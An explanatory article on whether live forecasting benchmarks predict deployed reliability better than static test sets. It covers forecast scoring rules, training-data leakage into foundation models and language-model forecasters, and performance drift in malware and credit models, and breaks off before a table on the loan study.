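# Live forecasting benchmarks and static test sets as predictors of reliability after deployment

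## What is the difference between a static test and a live one, and what is being claimed?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Benchmarks for forecasting models are mainly either static or live. For a static test set, researchers collect past data, keep them out of training, and score each model on them once. In a live benchmark, the organisers record every model's forecasts before the outcomes occur, score them as the outcomes arrive, and repeat the process for the next day, week or month.

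Most comparisons of large forecasting models use static test sets. Some researchers now argue that live scores would reveal more about reliability after deployment, meaning how well and how consistently a model performs on the inputs it receives in actual use. The argument is plausible and has some supporting evidence, but it is still a hypothesis.

### Some vocabulary

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many patients will come to its emergency department each day, and it has three years of daily counts. A model can do very well on the counts it was fitted to by memorising them, so the hospital's analyst fits the model on the first thirty months and holds back the last six. The model then forecasts those six months, and the analyst compares the forecasts with the actual counts. The six held-back months are the simplest kind of static test set.

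Every forecast has an origin, which is when it is made, and a horizon, which is how far ahead it extends. If the model forecasts the next seven days on Sunday night, using only the counts up to Sunday, the origin is Sunday night and the horizon is seven days. Tomorrow is usually easier to predict than next Sunday, so an error figure means little unless the horizon is also reported.

In the hospital's case, the analyst knows exactly what data the model was trained on, but this is not true for users of time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 or Google's TimesFM. Developers train these models on many thousands of series from different fields, and users apply them to new series without further training. Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training. The hospital could get a forecast from such a model within seconds, but it may be unable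 to find out whether the training data included its own counts or those of a neighbouring hospital in the same flu season.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasts of a single number usually get a MASE, or mean absolute scaled error, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed because the popular alternatives broke down on ordinary data. Percentage errors, for instance, become infinite when the true value is zero. MASE compares the model's errors with those of a naive forecast that repeats an earlier value:

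MASE = (average of |actual − forecast| over the test period) ÷ (average of |value − earlier value| over the training period)

The earlier value is the previous one or, for a seasonal naive forecast, the one from the same point in the last season. Suppose the hospital's last five training days brought 100, 120, 90, 110 and 100 patients. The day-to-day changes are 20, 30, 20 and 10, which average 20. The model forecasts 120 for each of the next two days, and 130 and 140 patients come. Its errors of 10 and 20 average 15, so the MASE is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. Because the divisor comes from the training period, a MASE of 1 does not mean the model did as well as the naive forecast on the test days. Repeating the last count of 100 would have given errors of 30 and 40, and a MASE of 1.75.

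Many forecasts are whole distributions: so much probability on 100 patients, so much on 140. The usual measure for them is the CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score. If F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most y, and x is the outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give an equivalent form that is easier to work by hand: the average distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Say the model puts even odds on 100 and 140 patients, and 140 come. The average distance to the outcome is 20, two draws differ by 20 on average, and the CRPS is 20 − 10 = 10 patients. A model that had simply answered 120 would have scored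 20, because for a single-value forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error. This lets researchers compare both kinds of forecast on one scale.

For yes-or-no events the standard measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors for both categories, rain and no rain, so older figures are twice as large. The CRPS extends the Brier score to quantities by adding up the scores for every question of the form "will the number be at most y?"

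Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging, and the squared difference has this property. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and a worse score, 0.30, for reporting that rain is certain. With the CRPS, too, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

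### Where the idea comes from

Meteorologists have long kept running records of their forecasts, and the statistician Philip Dawid developed a theory from this practice. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), he called the approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster uses the data so far to forecast the next value, adds the actual value to the data when it arrives, and forecasts again. At the end, a judge compares the full sequence of forecasts with the outcomes. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid sums up the main safeguard, that each forecast comes before its outcome, as "no peeping".

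The prequential principle, as stated in *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999), is that a judge should evaluate a forecaster using only the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes actually observed. Suppose someone states a chance of rain every morning for a year. The judge needs only the 365 probabilities and the 365 outcomes, and can check, for example, whether the average stated chance is close to the share of days on which it rained. The judge ignores the forecaster's theory of weather and what the forecast for Wednesday would have been if Tuesday had stayed dry. This method requires no access to the inside of a model, so it is useful when developers don't release their training data.

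Dawid also explained why the order of the data matters. Cross-validation, a common alternative, holds out each part of the data in turn and fits the model on the rest, so Tuesday's and Wednesday's data are each used to help predict the other. In *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid calls the resulting optimism "indirect substitution bias". Making each forecast from earlier data alone removes this bias.

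This theory does not prove that live benchmarks work. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid described the principle as "rather vague" and doubted that it was affecting what anybody did. The neat results hold for forecasts one step ahead. Dawid said of forecasts a week ahead, "I don't know what to do with it", and today's live benchmarks routinely use horizons of many steps. The approach also assumes that past predictive performance is a guide to future performance. Researchers have to measure whether that is true of a particular model in a changing world.

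Forecasting practitioners arrived at a similar procedure for more practical reasons. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that with a single split, an outlier or a sudden shift in level just after the split may make a poor model look better than a good one. The remedy is to move the forecast origin forward and test again. In Svetunkov's example, which uses a series of 25 observations, the analyst fits the model on the first 15 and forecasts the next three, then fits it on the first 16 and forecasts the next three, and so on up to 22. This gives eight origins and 24 forecast errors, instead of the three errors from a single split. Tashman (2000) reviewed such choices in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* and complained that researchers had never analysed them formally, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate or compare.

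Rolling-origin evaluation on historical data is a backtest, meaning that the model forecasts from a series of past dates, called origins, after the outcomes are known. This is fairly safe for the hospital's own model, because the analyst refits it at each origin using only the data available by then. A foundation model, however, has already been trained. If its training cutoff is December 2025, an analyst backtesting from March 2024 can withhold later data from its input but can't remove their influence from its weights.

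### The modern claim

Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Impermanent* that static benchmarks show whether a model carries over from one collection of time series to another, but show much less about whether its performance lasts as conditions change. They add that developers often train models on public datasets that later appear in benchmarks. They propose a live benchmark built on activity at GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It is meant to measure sustained performance instead of accuracy on one occasion.

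The paper leaves open "whether benchmark performance in static settings translates into reliable performance after deployment", and closes with the hope that others will use the benchmark to study this question. Its leaderboard stops on 12 February 2026, only a few months after the earliest forecast origin, and the paper contains no measurements from models in use.

Other papers make stronger claims. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes live testing as a change from the "known past" to the "unknown future", and offers its live platform for energy forecasts as a way to assess models' true ability to generalise. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) presents its weekly benchmark as a realistic test of performance in deployment.

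### Three things that "live" can mean

A live test has three features, each of which guards against a different problem. The data are newer than the model, so the answers cannot have been in its training set. The forecasts are recorded in advance, so nobody can try ten settings and report the one that happened to fit. Scoring repeats over many periods, so a lucky month counts for less and a slow decline becomes visible. Tests that are easier to run have some of these features but not all.

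| Test | Data newer than the model | Forecasts on record before the outcomes | Scoring over many periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test set of older data | No | No | No |
| Single test set from after the training cutoff | Yes | No | No |
| Backtest | No | No | Yes |
| Live benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test can have some features of a live test without having them all. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of electricity in the Nordic countries, compares forecasts, up to 96 hours ahead, of how much carbon dioxide the power supply emits per unit of electricity. One of its test sets contains only hours after the public release of the foundation models it compares. The researchers produced these forecasts after the outcomes were known, so they don't call the test live, although many people would. They also keep a forward-looking log,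 in which a scheduled job issues a forecast starting at each midnight. The job runs a few hours after midnight, so the first of the 96 hours have already passed, although the model receives data only up to midnight.

The distinction matters to anyone deciding which kind of benchmark to fund. A live benchmark needs data feeds, fixed deadlines and months of waiting. If live scores predict later performance better than static scores do, the whole advantage might come from the data being newer, and then a fresh static test set every year would do nearly as well.

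To illustrate repeated scoring, suppose two models forecast the same series for twelve periods. Model A has an error of 0.42 every time. Model B starts at 0.31 and gets worse by 0.02 each period, ending at 0.53. Both average 0.42, so they tie on a static test set covering all twelve periods. On one covering only the first six, B does better, with an average error of 0.36 against A's 0.42. But B's error has been higher than A's since period seven, and if the trend continues, it will reach 0.55 in period 13, nearly a third higher than A's.

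B's error might have risen because of a temporary disturbance, in which case it will drop back to 0.31 and B will again be the better choice. A's constant error is some evidence that the series has not become harder to predict, but it doesn't show how long B's error will stay high. The example doesn't require a live benchmark, because a backtest that listed scores for each period would show the same rise. A live leaderboard that displayed only a running average would hide it.

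### Four claims in one

The claim that live tests are more informative about reliability is too vague to check. It contains four narrower claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

1. Leakage inflates static scores. Information about the test outcomes has reached the models, so they do better on old data than on new data of equal difficulty. Researchers can check this by comparing scores from before and after the training cutoff. If the inflation were the same for every model, the scores would be too good but the order of the models would still be right.

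2. Static scores hide change. A model's error rises or falls over time by enough to matter to users, and a single average conceals it, as with model B. Checking this takes scores broken down by date.

3. Rankings move. The best model in one period is often not the best in the next. In *LiveHouse-TS* the lead alternated among four models over four weekly snapshots. Four weeks are too few to tell a real change in the models' relative skill from chance, particularly if the leaders are close together.

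4. Live scores predict later performance better than static scores do. This is the one that matters most to someone choosing a model, and it is the hardest to test, because it takes a static score, a live score and a later result for the same models. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) comes near it for language models: the most recent year's score was the best single-year predictor of the next year's, and older scores predicted progressively worse. But the researchers obtained those yearly scores by grouping the results on datasets that span many years. Their finding favours recent data, and leaves open whether recording forecasts in advance adds anything.

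People often cite changing model rankings as a reason for live testing, but these changes can also be evidence against the claim that live tests better predict reliability after deployment. If the order of the models reshuffles every week, last week's live ranking is a poor guide to next week's, and an average over a large static test set might be a better guide.

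## How does information about the answers get into a static test, and how much does it raise scores?

The hospital's analyst can prevent leakage by keeping the last six months of counts out of training, but users of a time-series foundation model can't choose its training data, which often comes from the same public archives that benchmark designers use.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). In direct leakage, the training data included the test series itself. In indirect leakage, it included a related series from the same dates. For example, training on a neighbouring hospital's counts gives a model information about when that winter's flu wave arrived, which it could not have in real use.

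### Test series in the training data

Meyer and colleagues traced which datasets had been used to train and to test 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6%, or about 24, had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models, so only those could support a fair comparison of all 22 on unseen data. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM. Each team's choice was reasonable, but a table comparing all four models on that dataset would favour the two trained on it.

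Even careful researchers can miss an overlap, because archives rename and rescale data. One archive's "Elecdemand" is part of the Australian electricity data divided by 1,000. Different data can also look the same. Two other collections include ride-hailing datasets with the same name, year and cited source, but one covers Uber and the other Lyft. Researchers have to compare the actual values to be sure whether two datasets overlap.

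Direct leakage seemed to improve scores a great deal in one experiment. Aksu and colleagues, who built the GIFT-Eval benchmark, compared the published version of the forecasting model Moirai, whose training data included 0.1% of their test data, with a version they trained on data with no overlap. Meyer and colleagues averaged the results and found that the version with leakage had a lower percentage error, by 8 percentage points at short horizons and 29 at long ones. The advantage was 4 points for the smallest model size and 34 for the largest.

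These averages are rough. The two versions' training data differed in other ways besides the overlap, which may explain part of the gap. The results table also repeats six pairs of figures under two datasets, which looks like a copying error.

### Related series from the same dates

In an experiment described by Meyer and colleagues, Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) tested indirect leakage with transport data from Madrid. They trained two models to forecast metro ridership, using bus, road and train traffic but no metro data. One model's training data ended where the metro test period began, while the other's continued to the end of the test period. The model with the overlapping dates had an average error of 248, about 43% lower than the other model's 439.

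Nearly all the training series in Madrid moved closely with the metro, so Meyer and colleagues tried a case with a smaller share of related series. They trained a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Britain's FTSE 100, and had it forecast the American S&P 500, which was not in the training data, for 2020. They trained one version with data for the seven indices ending in December 2019 and another with data running to December 2020, which included the crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

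Over ten runs, the version trained on the crash had a 12% lower average error up to the start of May and did better in eight of the ten. After that, the two versions had about the same error. The leaked data made up less than 1% of the training observations. Meyer and colleagues suspect that large foundation models are even more susceptible to leakage, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the size of the effect in those models.

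### A measurement on a released model

To measure how much leakage helps a released model, researchers need test data that were certainly in its training set and comparable data that were not. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found both for Chronos, whose training files are public and contain daily rainfall from some American rain gauges but not from others in the same national network.

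Yang and colleagues took 300 stretches of 576 days from gauges in the files and matched 299 of them, day by day, to the training data. For comparison, they took 300 stretches from the same years at gauges that were not in the files, typically 39 km from the nearest gauge that was. Chronos received the first 512 days of each stretch and forecast the remaining 64.

MASE was useless here. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median of Chronos's forecasts was zero on most days, and its MASE matched to four decimal places that of a forecast that it would never rain. The researchers instead used cross-entropy, which Chronos's developers minimised in training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, summed over the forecast, so lower is better.

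Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on than on those it had not. So did five models from other families whose developers do not list these gauges in their training data, which suggests that the rainfall there was harder to forecast. After allowing for difficulty, Yang and colleagues concluded that any advantage linked to training on a gauge's record was at most about 5 to 6% of cross-entropy. For one version of Chronos, an advantage of that size would mean assigning about 10% more probability to the actual values, on average.

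This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The study could have reliably detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more, and the upper limit on the advantage is lower than that because the measured difference happened to favor the comparison gauges. Those gauges had also recorded many of the same storms as gauges in the training files, so the result covers only the extra benefit of having seen the exact series. It also covers only one family of models and one kind of data.

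A further experiment helps explain why the effect was small. The researchers continued training six models on rainfall data in which they had planted copies of certain series. Chronos had to be trained on an exact copy about 10 to 20 times, depending on the model's size, before it forecast that series detectably better than series it had never been trained on. The researchers estimate that its original training had included each day of a gauge's record about once, and almost never a whole 576-day stretch.

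TimesFM needed about 10 exposures to an exact copy of a series before it improved. It also improved after 40 exposures to near-copies of a series, or 20 to blends of it with other series, so indirect leakage is a more serious concern for that model. The small version of Moirai showed no improvement after 320 exposures. This seems to contradict the GIFT-Eval experiment, but the small version gained least in that experiment, and Yang and colleagues could not train the large version stably enough to test it.

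### Testing on data newer than the models

Meyer and colleagues propose that every test observation be later than the last training date of every model compared. This rules out both direct and indirect leakage. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, built such a test with a forecast origin of 1 January 2026 and six pretrained models, all released before that date. They compared these with four classical methods and three models they trained on each dataset. The table gives the MASE of the best performer of each type.

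| Data | Best pretrained | Best trained on the dataset | Best classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.928 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.073 | 1.202 | 1.499 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.620 | 0.786 | 0.746 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.043 | 1.093 | 1.191 |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.895 | 0.903 | 1.024 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.227 | 1.045 |
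| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.539 | 2.405 |

The pretrained models did best on five of the seven groups. Theta, a simple statistical method from 2000, did best on electricity, although its lead over several pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, none of the thirteen methods differed detectably from a seasonal naive forecast.

Leakage does not explain all of the pretrained models' good results, since they also did well on data that nobody had when the models were released. But the size of their lead depends heavily on which method they are compared with. On air quality, they beat the best classical method by 13%, and a neural network trained on that dataset by less than 1%. The study has no matching test on older data, so we can't use it to estimate how much leakage had raised the same models' scores on older tests.

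The lead was largest on Wikipedia page views, at 28% over the best classical method for the weekly data. TimesFM was trained mostly on page views up to late 2023, according to its developers, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspected that familiarity with this kind of data was helping, even though the test period was new. They ranked the pretrained models on each series and compared the TimesFM and Chronos families. TimesFM ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. Both families forecast the same series, so this can't be because one family had easier series to forecast.

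The effect is small, and the evidence for it comes from one domain, one model's training data and a single forecast origin. TimesFM might forecast page views well for some other reason, such as its design. If the explanation is right, a live benchmark has the same problem as a later static test set, because new page views behave much like those of 2023.

Whether familiarity should count as leakage depends on how people will use the model. For someone who forecasts web traffic, it is an advantage that should last after deployment. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that pretraining is meant to teach a model the domain. The hospital, however, can't assume that the model that best forecasts Wikipedia page views will also best forecast emergency visits. It needs a test on data similar to its own, even if a more recent test on page views is available.

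The researchers scored these models after the outcomes were known, so a test doesn't have to be live to avoid overlap with the training data. But a fixed test set of this kind avoids this overlap only until developers train new models on data from the same period.

### Detecting and removing leakage afterwards

If a test set is already in wide use, researchers can look for signs that a model has trained on it. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) briefly train the model further on the suspect dataset, measure how far its error falls and how much its weights change, and take the ratio of the two. A model that has already trained on the data should improve quickly with little change to its weights.

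An easy dataset can produce the same pattern, so Li and colleagues also run the procedure on four reference models that were never pretrained on time series. They look for cases where the suspect model adapts unusually efficiently by comparison. They set the threshold for flagging a dataset high enough to avoid flagging any in a validation group they believed to be clean.

The method beat ten alternatives, but it is not reliable enough to settle a dispute. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on leaked and clean datasets, was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure relies on developers' own documentation of their training data. On 50 recent datasets that the models could not have seen, the method correctly answered "clean" 97% of the time, but a method that always answered "clean" would have scored 100%.

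Language models pose a different problem because, when asked to forecast a named quantity for a given date, such as "US inflation in March 2019", they may remember the figure. *Recall Residualisation* proposes correcting for this by asking the model for its forecasts and, separately, for the values it remembers. Regression then removes the part of the forecasts that the remembered values explain, and the remainder is compared with the actual values. Across four benchmarks and five language models, correlations as high as 0.93 fell to 0.17 or less.

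This result shows that such benchmarks can't provide good evidence of forecasting skill, but it doesn't prove that the models had little. If a model has memorized every value perfectly, the remainder will have no correlation with the truth, however well the model would have forecast without its memory. Dedicated time-series models, which receive only a series of numbers, did about as well on the same data as a simple forecast from the previous value, so there was no sign that they had memorized the answers.

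### How backtests of language models leak

Researchers also use language models to forecast events such as elections. Waiting for outcomes is slow, so they often test the models on past events instead, which is called backtesting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the answers can leak into these tests through the training data, search results and the choice of questions.

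Answers can leak into a model's training data because its stated cutoff is only approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When researchers stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not be certain that this was leakage, because by October there was already talk of a visit. They recommend using the model's release date instead, or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

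The choice of questions can reveal answers even if the model has no information about the events. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The traveller must already know the answer to grade the prediction, and in 2035 only "yes" could be certain. Similarly, suppose a backtest in 2025 includes the question of whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. A model with the information that it is being backtested in 2025 could infer that she did not, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another. Test designers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

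Search results leak more often. Many forecasting systems can search the web, and researchers try to restrict them to pages from before the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked about 100 pages returned by Google search, with its date filter on, for each of 393 questions. At least one page contained major information from after the date for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave away the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

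Some of the leaks were hard to spot. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024. Even when the pages are old, their ranking in search results can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

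El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. When given only the clean pages, a language model had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. When given only the pages that leaked strongly, it scored 0.108. The effect on an ordinary backtest is probably smaller, because a search returns a mixture of pages and many questions have no page that gives the answer.

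Several teams have tried to close this route:

- *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines date filters with a language model that looks for leaks, and blocks the sites that publish the answers.
- *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) excludes news feeds and the open web altogether.
- *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) has the model date every fact it uses and leave out any that might be too recent. This relies on the model's cooperation, and earlier research found that instructions in a prompt do not stop models from using what they remember.
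- Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, let models search only a frozen archive of Reddit posts from before the forecast date.

In the last of these studies, search still improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. Leakage may therefore not explain all of the benefit of search in earlier backtests. But Ye and colleagues kept only questions on which the archive held strong evidence, and they judged that evidence when they already knew the outcomes. This selection probably made search look more useful than it would be on ordinary questions.

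Recording forecasts before the outcomes exist would prevent all these leaks, but scoring would have to wait until the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues admit they have no proof that the flaws they found raised any published score.

### Why comparing old and new scores can mislead

Comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff can suggest leakage where there is none. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading language models using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so there was no leakage to find. Four of the five still did better, relative to human crowd forecasts, on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score. This is probably because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, and their knowledge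 then goes out of date.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that more data of the same kind can't show how much leakage improves a model's score. Suppose a model averages a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. Its score without leakage is unobserved and could be as high as 1, so leakage could have lowered the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. Scores from after the cutoff don't narrow this range, because the model's performance without leakage may have changed between the two periods.

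For rainfall, comparing old and new scores would have led to the opposite error, missing any leakage that existed. Chronos forecast rain from June 2024 onwards better than rain from the early 2010s, even in the series it had trained on, because the later rainfall was easier to forecast.

A small amount of leakage can still have a large effect. If a model would forecast p without leakage, the outcome is o, and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, the Brier score falls from (p − o)² to (1 − w)²(p − o)². Suppose the model would forecast 40% without leakage and the event happens, giving a score of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the way to the score of 0 it would get by knowing the answer.

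To test this on real questions, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same text, except that one copy's text also stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions. That copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01 on questions whose outcome appeared in one document, and by 0.063 on questions whose outcome appeared in 64. The gain was largest on the questions that were hardest for the other copy.

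Measuring leakage in a released model requires a comparison, either with a similar model that can't have seen the answers or between the model's errors just before and just after its training cutoff. A sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff suggests leakage, because the model's knowledge should otherwise fade gradually. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in most of the leading models they tested, though they could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. They found a jump of 0.078 at the cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but in only one of two comparisons and with just 60 questions from before the cutoff. On dated programming problems, the success rates of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each dropped by about 9 percentage points at their cutoffs.

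Leakage probably helps some models more than others, which matters to anyone choosing between them. Developers train on different datasets, the largest Moirai gained far more than the smallest, and some models memorise a series after many fewer exposures than others. But these studies measure changes in scores, and do not test whether removing the leakage from a static leaderboard would change which model ranks first.

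## How does a model's performance change as time passes?

Even without leakage, a test score measures how a model did on data from one period. Later data may differ, which researchers call drift. Some kinds of drift make a model less accurate, some make its probabilities wrong, and some do no harm.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x be the information a model receives and y the outcome it predicts. P(x) describes how common each kind of input is, P(y) how common each outcome is, and P(y given x) how likely each outcome is for a particular input.

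Suppose the hospital uses a model to predict which emergency patients will need a bed. Half the patients are elderly, and 60% of the elderly patients need a bed, compared with 10% of the others. The model gives exactly these probabilities, so it is well calibrated, meaning events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. If the hospital expects a patient to need a bed whenever the probability is above 50%, it is right about 60% of the elderly patients and 90% of the others, so its accuracy is 75%.

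If the share of elderly patients rises to 80%, P(x) has changed. Accuracy falls to 66% because more of the patients are hard to predict, but the model's probabilities are still correct. Calibration gets worse only if the model's probabilities were already wrong for the kind of patient that has become more common. Many changes in P(x) do no harm, such as an increase in patients from another district who are otherwise similar.

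If doctors adopt stricter rules and only 40% of elderly patients get a bed, P(y given x) has changed. Accuracy falls to 65%, and the model's 60% forecasts are now 20 points too high. If the new rules were more generous and 90% got a bed, the forecasts would be 30 points too low, but accuracy would rise to 90%, which could hide the worse calibration.

*TESSERACT* (2018) tested how P(y) affects detectors of malicious Android apps by removing harmless apps from the test data to vary the share of malware. The detectors' recall, the share of malware they caught, stayed the same. Their precision, the share of flagged apps that were malware, rose as malware became more common.

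To see why, take a detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it flags 80 of them and 45 harmless ones, so its precision is 64%. If only 50 are malware, it flags 40 of them and about 48 harmless ones, and its precision is 46%. The usual score in this field is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

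In this example, the F1 score falls from 0.71 to 0.58, although the detector is as good as before at telling malware from harmless apps. Calibration gets worse, because a flagged app used to have a 64% chance of being malware and now has a 46% chance. The change in P(y), the share of apps that are malware, has also changed P(y given x), so the three kinds of drift can't always be separated.

Researchers use the names for these changes inconsistently. "Concept drift" often means a change in P(y given x), but some papers use it for any drift. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) considers several kinds of "distribution shift", all with P(y given x) held constant.

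### What an average hides

Models A and B in the earlier example had the same average, although B was getting worse, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the periods. This matters for malware detectors. Studies had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99, often after mixing old and new apps in training and testing. *TESSERACT* trained three published detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. Their average F1 scores were 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64.

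Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and four years of testing. They compared Drebin, a traditional detector, with DeepDrebin, which applies deep learning to the same information about each app. The table gives each detector's average monthly F1.

| Detector | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
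| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The four-year average of 0.50 greatly understates how well Drebin works for someone who replaces it after a year, and overstates how well it works for someone who has already used it for two. In the last three months of the test, it scored 0.14. Over two years, the deep learning detector had seemed to hold up better than Drebin, but over four years the two did about equally well.

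Both studies were backtests, so the researchers found the decline without a live benchmark.

### How common is decline?

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) looked for similar declines in other fields. They trained models on data from earlier years, then compared their scores on held-out data from those years with their scores on later data. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 79.5% at identifying a student's gender from a yearbook photo, and from 58.1% to 54.1% at identifying land use from satellite images. Across six tasks, the average fall was 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score. The paper's summary gives a larger figure, 20%.

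*Wild-Time* can't show how common such declines are, because its datasets were chosen partly because performance on them dropped substantially. Yao and colleagues left out a rainfall dataset because performance barely changed. A model trained only on earlier months classified 46.1% of later cases correctly, and one trained on a mixture of both periods classified 47.6% correctly. They also left out a drug dataset because the drop was too sudden. Even on the datasets they kept, performance did not always get worse with time. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

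Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how often models get worse over time. They tested 128 combinations, pairing four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. In each trial, they trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a random number of days later, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training. They ran 20,000 trials with different dates and reported degradation in 91% of the combinations.

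That figure is hard to interpret, because the paper gives no threshold for what counts as degradation. Also, 11 of the 32 datasets are share prices, which can rise above anything in the training year. Two of the four model types are built from decision trees, which can't forecast much above the highest value in their training data, so their errors grow when prices climb past it. Those errors are little evidence of how the models would perform on data that stay within the training range.

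Vela and colleagues also found models whose error hardly changed for several years, including one for weather and one for hospital patients. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. The amount of drift in the data therefore doesn't determine how fast a model deteriorates. In other cases, the median error stayed level while the gap between good and bad results widened, so users would have found the model less dependable.

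Later studies have found both decline and stability. In *Dyport*, a benchmark for predicting new biomedical discoveries, models trained on data up to 2015 did gradually worse with each year from 2016 to 2022. But a detector of malicious PDF files tested by Kan and colleagues averaged an F1 of 0.97 over ten weeks with no lasting decline, though that may have been too short a period for one to appear.

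The same method's performance can decline over time on one dataset and hold steady or improve on another. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten Android malware detectors on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Although they updated each detector every month with the correct labels for 400 apps, every detector lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points of F1 per month. They also ran five of the methods on three older datasets. F1 was nearly flat on one, mostly rose on another and fell only slightly on the third.

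On one older dataset, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month when it received 50 labels a month, but its confidence became a worse guide to which of its predictions were wrong. The probability that it was less confident in a wrong prediction than in a right one fell from 0.76 to 0.46 over the same period, slightly worse than guessing.

### A credit model over nine years

Organisations can respond to drift by correcting a model's probabilities or by retraining it. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these options with data on 1.35 million American loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict which borrowers would default, then simulated its use on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

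AUC measures how well the model ranked borrowers. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted default rate and the actual one. The table shows averages over the nine years.

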